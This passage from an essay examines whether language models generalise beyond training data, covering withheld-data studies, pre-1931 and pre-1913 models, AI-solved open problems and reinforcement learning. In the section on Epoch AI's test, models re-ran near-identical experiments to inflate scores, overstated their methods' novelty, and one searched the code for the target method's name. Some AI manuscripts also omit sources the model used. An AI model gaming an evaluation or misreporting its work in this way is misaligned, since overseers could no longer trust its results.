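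In a later version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues largely answer the point about size, but not the one about computation. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and found the same pattern. They also trained two existing language models further on the puzzles. On a new pairing of familiar operations, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters got 8.5% right and Qwen3 with 14 billion got 0.01%.

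Limited variety may be a bigger problem than size. With two operations there are only four pairings, and the models trained on at most three of them. When Raventós and colleagues trained models on few tasks, those models also behaved as if no other tasks existed. Adding a third operation didn't help much, but a model trained on hundreds might learn to combine operations in general. The models here quickly learned an unseen pairing once it made up just about 0.015% of the data for further training.

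### Models that have read only old text

Some researchers withhold everything written after a certain date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" of the same design on web text, using the same amount of computation.

They then tested whether models trained on old text could learn Python, a programming language invented decades after the cutoff. Each prompt included example programs, and each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones but improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were either single lines, such as one that added two inputs, or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each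 letter forward by five, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but with 100 attempts, a model that copies an example and varies it slightly will sometimes be right by luck. Still, this experiment comes closer than most to what Rogers said was missing, in-context learning with structures that weren't in the training data, since text from 1930 contains no computer programs, though it does contain algebra and codes.

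Removing all later knowledge was difficult. Old books come with modern introductions and footnotes, and some documents are misdated. Despite filtering, the 13-billion-parameter talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, and an earlier version could name laws that Roosevelt signed as president. Developers also used Claude models to train the chat version, which gave its responses some modern traits.

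In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took more precautions with TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, after removing library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from the text. For instruction tuning, they accepted a response only if its words, apart from common function words such as "the", came from a pre-1913 passage.

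To look for leaks, they measured how well models predicted descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Models with historical cutoffs were worse at predicting descriptions of events after their cutoff, while Llama 3.1 did about equally well for every period. Levine and colleagues had found a similar decline for talkie, even though it had knowledge of the war. Worse average predictions can therefore show that a model lacks most later knowledge, but they can't rule out particular leaks.

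Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They propose tests of this kind but report no results. A success would be hard to explain by similar training data, but a single misdated physics textbook could spoil the test. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because existing models trained only on old text are weak by current standards. On ARC Challenge, where guessing scores about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 28% and talkie 36%, compared with 52% for a modern model with 4 billion parameters.

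### What was missing and what remained

| Study | Withheld | What remained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misra and Mahowald | Phrases like "a beautiful five days" | Related phrases such as "a few days" | 47% correct, compared with 70% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Zero as a number | Other digits, and 0 at the end of answers | Failure without examples, over 60% with 64 |
| Raventós and colleagues | All but a fixed set of regression tasks | At least 32,768 tasks of the same kind | Nearly ideal on new tasks |
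| Goddard and colleagues | The last 6% or so of possible directions | All the other directions | Equally good on both |
| Yadlowsky and colleagues | Averages of lines and waves | Lines and waves separately | Erratic predictions |
| Zhao and colleagues | One pairing of two letter operations | The other three pairings | 0.01% correct |
| Levine and colleagues | Text from after 1930 | Older text, and Python examples in the prompt | A few very simple programs |

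The amount of data withheld doesn't predict whether a model will succeed on the withheld cases. Raventós and colleagues withheld infinitely many tasks and their models could solve new ones, while Zhao and colleagues withheld one pairing out of four and their models failed. Success may be more likely when the remaining data are varied enough that a general method is easier to learn than a list of cases. The variety also has to be of the right kind. A model doesn't learn to add a wave to a line from thousands of waves, but it can learn something about "a beautiful five days" from thousands of phrases such as "a few days".

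The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this. A direct test would repeat the letter puzzles with 2, 20 and 200 operations, withhold the same share of pairings each time, and measure whether the models begin to solve the withheld ones. If they did, sceptics and believers could also make definite predictions about how many operations are needed.

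## What new mathematical results and reinforcement learning show

Researchers can use open problems in mathematics to test large models without retraining them. If nobody knew the answer when developers trained a model, the model can't have copied it from a training document. In 2026, AI models solved dozens of well-known open problems.

### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 model to refute the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about maps made of polynomials. With one variable, a polynomial whose slope is a non-zero constant is a straight line, such as $3x + 2$, and subtracting 2 and dividing by 3 undoes it. With several variables, the Jacobian determinant replaces the slope. It measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant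 is a non-zero constant, another polynomial map undoes the first.

The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* describes the counterexample as a map from three-dimensional space to itself that has the required determinant but can't be reversed. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the check was complete by the next morning. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook recounts that a couple of days after the discovery, Claude still answered that nobody had found a counterexample. This is weak evidence by itself that the counterexample was missing from Claude's training data, because a model can fail to recall something it was trained on, but no mathematician knew of a counterexample before the discovery either.

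We can't tell from the map how the model found it. The model may have worked out why such a map should exist, or tried many candidates until one worked. We learn more from a proof, because it includes the argument as well as the answer.

### An operator with no invariant subspace

On December 2, Anthropic released a paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a linear rule that sends each vector in a space to a vector in the same space, and a subspace is invariant if the rule keeps its vectors inside it. For example, when a globe spins, its axis stays still and the plane of its equator turns within itself, so both are invariant. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. The paper constructs an operator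 that has no such subspace.

Claude had no correct answer to copy. *Universal operators on Banach spaces* (2026), from November, still described the problem as open, and some preprints from 2023 had claimed to prove the opposite.

An internal Claude research model produced the paper and a formal proof, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed it, and improved the presentation. The auditors rebuilt the formal proof, written in the proof language Lean, and it passed three separate checking programs. They also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples in Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles, so another one of those would not have settled the problem.

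### Spanning trees in linear time

Given the cost of each possible cable between a set of towns, the minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects them all. On November 23, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network.

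In the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that researchers already had a linear-time algorithm that used random choices. The best known algorithm without random choices was slower by a factor of $\alpha(n)$, the inverse of the Ackermann function. This factor grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build, so removing it matters for theory but hardly at all for practice. Aaronson calls closing this gap a huge open problem and says that his wife worked on it for about two years.

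Khanna and colleagues wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

The history of this problem also shows that searching for the answer might reveal little. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm and proved that it was as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, but they could not determine how fast that was. If the new algorithm works by comparing costs, as theirs does, then theirs must also run in linear time. A linear-time algorithm would then have been in the literature for 24 years, and the model would have supplied a way to prove that one exists.

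### Known techniques and new ideas

On the same day in November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ below, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant of a large grid. The conjecture says that for the permanent, the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any power of the grid's width $n$. Anthropic's proof shows that it is at least

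$$2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

for some positive constant $c$. Any fixed power $n^k$ equals $2^{k\log n}$ (taking logarithms to base 2), which is eventually smaller.

Aaronson's first impression is that both proofs seem to use a highly nontrivial form of compression and end with diagonalization, "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalization constructs something that isn't on a list by making it differ from the first item in the first position, from the second item in the second position, and so on. Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme aimed at this kind of question. The similarity of the two proofs suggests that both models could find the approach using techniques they had learned, although people also sometimes make the same discovery at the same time.

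*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) is a broader assessment. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by AI, grouped into 372 families of problems. Ying Xie of Kennesaw State University examined 38 prominent families and graded the main device in each proof. In the tables, Xie labelled 11 devices simply as "new", 9 as combinations of known methods and 1 as incremental. The other 17 had mixed or qualified labels, such as "combination leaning new".

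AI models did the initial readings and searches for these grades. A device counted as new if they found no precedent, so any precedent they missed would have inflated the number of new devices. A device could also count as new when all its parts were classical, so even the top grade doesn't show that the model did more than recombine what it had learned.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture combines new and existing mathematics. The conjecture says that certain systems of equations are very hard to solve even approximately, when some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations. Xie grades the proof's central device as new, but it is designed so that an existing theorem applies unchanged. A notice on Aaronson's blog for a lecture by the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz lists a similar split, with an hour on key ideas from the field and an hour on "the new construction". The proof that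 Thompson's group F is not amenable applies a 1983 theorem to a problem where Xie found no earlier use of it.

Some of the manuscripts also leave out their sources. One manuscript, on the motion of charged particles, uses a quantity related to earlier work by Cheverry and Ibrahim. The published summary of the model's reasoning cites that work six times, but the manuscript never cites it. The citations in the summary are unusually direct evidence that a model relied on a particular source. Someone who read only the manuscript might have thought the idea was new.

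None of the 38 families introduced a foundational theory on the scale of perfectoid spaces, a framework that has reshaped parts of number theory. This limits how original the proofs are, but it doesn't show that models are less original than most researchers, because hardly any human mathematician has produced such a theory.

### What a new answer rules out

A correct proof of an open problem can't have been copied whole, but the model may still have interpolated between methods by adapting or combining techniques from different papers. Rogers and Luccioni ask whether anything in the training data could have been the basis of an answer. For a famous problem there is always a great deal, since a problem usually becomes famous because many people have written about it. Zeng and colleagues could remove the number zero from their training problems, but nobody could remove every relevant idea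 about operators from Claude's training data and still expect a proof.

The related material may also be very recent. OpenAI's October release included an operator with no hyperinvariant subspace. A hyperinvariant subspace must be invariant under a whole family of operators, so ruling one out is a weaker result than the one Claude proved in December. Anthropic hasn't said whether the December model was exposed to the October proof.

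The new results make "merely interpolation" a less plausible description. Mathematicians had read much of the same literature and had failed to solve these problems for decades, so the necessary combinations can't have been obvious. If models found them by interpolating, then interpolation can produce results that experts couldn't. A sceptic can reply that a model may succeed by trying far more combinations than a person could. We can't settle this from a list of solved problems, because it doesn't include the number of failed attempts.

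People may also contribute encouragement, which doesn't appear in a proof. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had initially doubted its own result about the Riemann zeta function and reached it only after some encouraging prompts. The company suggested that the doubt might come from training text about how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. If so, the training data made the model less likely to use an ability it had.

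### A training method that models failed to invent

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models can invent by asking them to develop a new training method. It compared the results with SDPO, a method that people had recently published and that Epoch AI had chosen in advance as the target (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, which helps a model learn from its mistakes. Earlier methods used only a score for each attempt, while SDPO also uses written feedback, such as the error message from a failed program, to adjust the individual tokens of the attempt.

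The training data for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did not include the SDPO paper. Epoch gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments but no internet access. It later tried two newer models whose training data probably included the paper, and also gave Fable 5 the paper's text.

| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% after adjusting for slower training |
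| Claude Fable 5 | None | No real improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably in training data | Highest score in the test, but below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably in training data | Tried SDPO and gave up on it |
| Claude Fable 5 | Paper supplied | Below SDPO |

Sol's small gain seems to have come from methods it had already learned. Sol and Fable 5 also repeated nearly identical training runs, which can produce a better score by chance. Their write-ups described their methods as newer than they were. Owen and Bye exclude the gains from repetition.

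GPT-6 Astra built its method from a partial version of SDPO and searched the code it had been given for that name, so its higher score isn't evidence of invention. The score also doesn't establish how much knowing the method helps, because Astra is a newer model. Comparing Fable 5 with and without the paper is a better test of that, and Fable 5 didn't match SDPO even with the paper. This complicates the original result, because a model that can't make a method work even with instructions may fail to invent it partly through poor execution rather than a lack of ideas.

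Prime Intellect, an AI company, reports a similar outcome from a research experiment. In earlier runs the agents had struggled to find new ideas, possibly because they concentrated on existing proposals, so the company cut off their internet access. The agents still produced no fundamentally new method, and everything that worked resembled something in the literature. Even offline, though, they could draw on what they had learned from papers in training.

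These results don't show that models can invent in mathematics but not in machine learning. Epoch set one target and tested two models that hadn't seen it, whereas the mathematical results come from many problems, and we hear mainly about the ones that models solved. Most human researchers would also fail if asked to match a particular paper they hadn't read. Feedback may matter too, because a proof checker can identify exactly which step is wrong, while a training experiment gives a noisy score after hours of computation.

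### Training on successful attempts

Reinforcement learning complicates the question of what a model's training data contains. In the version used for mathematics and programming, the model writes many solutions to a problem, and a program gives each a reward $r$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to increase the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r]$$

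The simplest version of reinforcement learning makes every token of the successful attempts more probable. The model then trains on its own solutions, which a search of the pretraining data wouldn't find.

Reinforcement learning weakens Rogers and Luccioni's claim that language models can get new knowledge only from people. If one of a hundred attempted proofs passes the checker, the model learns that its approach works, even though that approach may not be written down anywhere. One can still say that the ability came from training data if that data includes the model's own discoveries.

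However, if every attempt fails, every reward is zero and the model has no success to learn from. This kind of reinforcement learning must therefore start with tasks the model can already do occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether the training adds anything to what the model could already do occasionally. They used a metric called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model has a probability $q$ of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of success within $k$ attempts is

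$$1-(1-q)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance of solving half of the problems and no chance of solving the rest.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 45% |
| 16 | 15% | 50% |
| 128 | 72% | 50% |
| 1,024 | Over 99% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful, but it can solve fewer of the problems. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on mathematics benchmarks. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the Minerva benchmark than its trained version did.

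Some successes that came only after many attempts could have been lucky guesses, so the researchers read solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, there were 25 questions that the base model answered correctly in less than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one solution was valid. The researchers also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. They conclude that the training they studied makes existing abilities more reliable but doesn't add new ones. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions did enable it to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

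This is good evidence about those models, and it supports the view that later training mostly brings out what pretraining taught. But calling an ability "already present in the base model" becomes less meaningful as tasks get longer. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and a base model gets each right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about one in $10^{15}$, too low for any realistic number of attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the chance rises to about 8%, so training can put a proof within reach even when the base model could already do each step. The researchers limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest that longer training or more interaction with an environment might do more.

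### Learning to combine skills by trial and error

Yuan, Chen and colleagues disagree with that conclusion in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They first taught a model individual functions that transform strings of letters. For instance, if one function reverses a word and another doubles each letter, applying both to "cat" gives "ttaacc". They then trained the model on pairs of functions with reinforcement learning, and it learned to handle longer chains and pairs it hadn't practised. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not achieve this. They regard the ability to combine functions as a new skill, much as it would be under Arora and Goyal's theory.

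Practising separate skills doesn't seem to be enough for a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on individual mathematical skills often brought accuracy on them above 69%, but the models mostly failed when a problem needed two of those skills together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a different strategy from the one the models had practised. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but practice on separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

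*Select and Improve* (2026) partly contradicts Yuan and colleagues. The experiment used chains of algebra problems in which each part depends on the previous part's result. When the initial training included worked examples with two parts, reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five. Without such examples, it didn't help, even though the model had learned the separate skills. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can extend an existing ability to combine skills but can't create a missing one, and they acknowledge the tension with the earlier result.

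The difficulty of the training problems may explain some of the disagreement. If a model has a 10% chance of completing each part, it will finish a two-part chain about once in 100 attempts but a five-part chain only once in 100,000. Yuan and colleagues trained their model on pairs, so it could plausibly earn some early rewards, whereas the training chains in *Select and Improve* had at least three parts. Yuan and colleagues also started from a language model whose training data surely included text about nested functions, so this kind of combination was probably not new to it.

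Reinforcement learning could still take a model well beyond its starting point if it proceeds in stages. A model that gets each part of a problem right 10% of the time would need about 10,000 attempts to solve a four-part chain. If practice on two-part chains raises that rate to 90%, the model can solve a four-part chain about two times in three, and those successes can then train it on longer ones. If researchers compared only the first and last versions, giving each 128 attempts per problem, the final model would appear to have gained a new ability, even if each stage only strengthened something the previous version could occasionally do.

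Nobody has published such a comparison for the models that solved the open problems. OpenAI could give the spanning-tree problem many times to the version of GPT-6.2 Astra from before reinforcement learning and check whether the main ideas ever appear.
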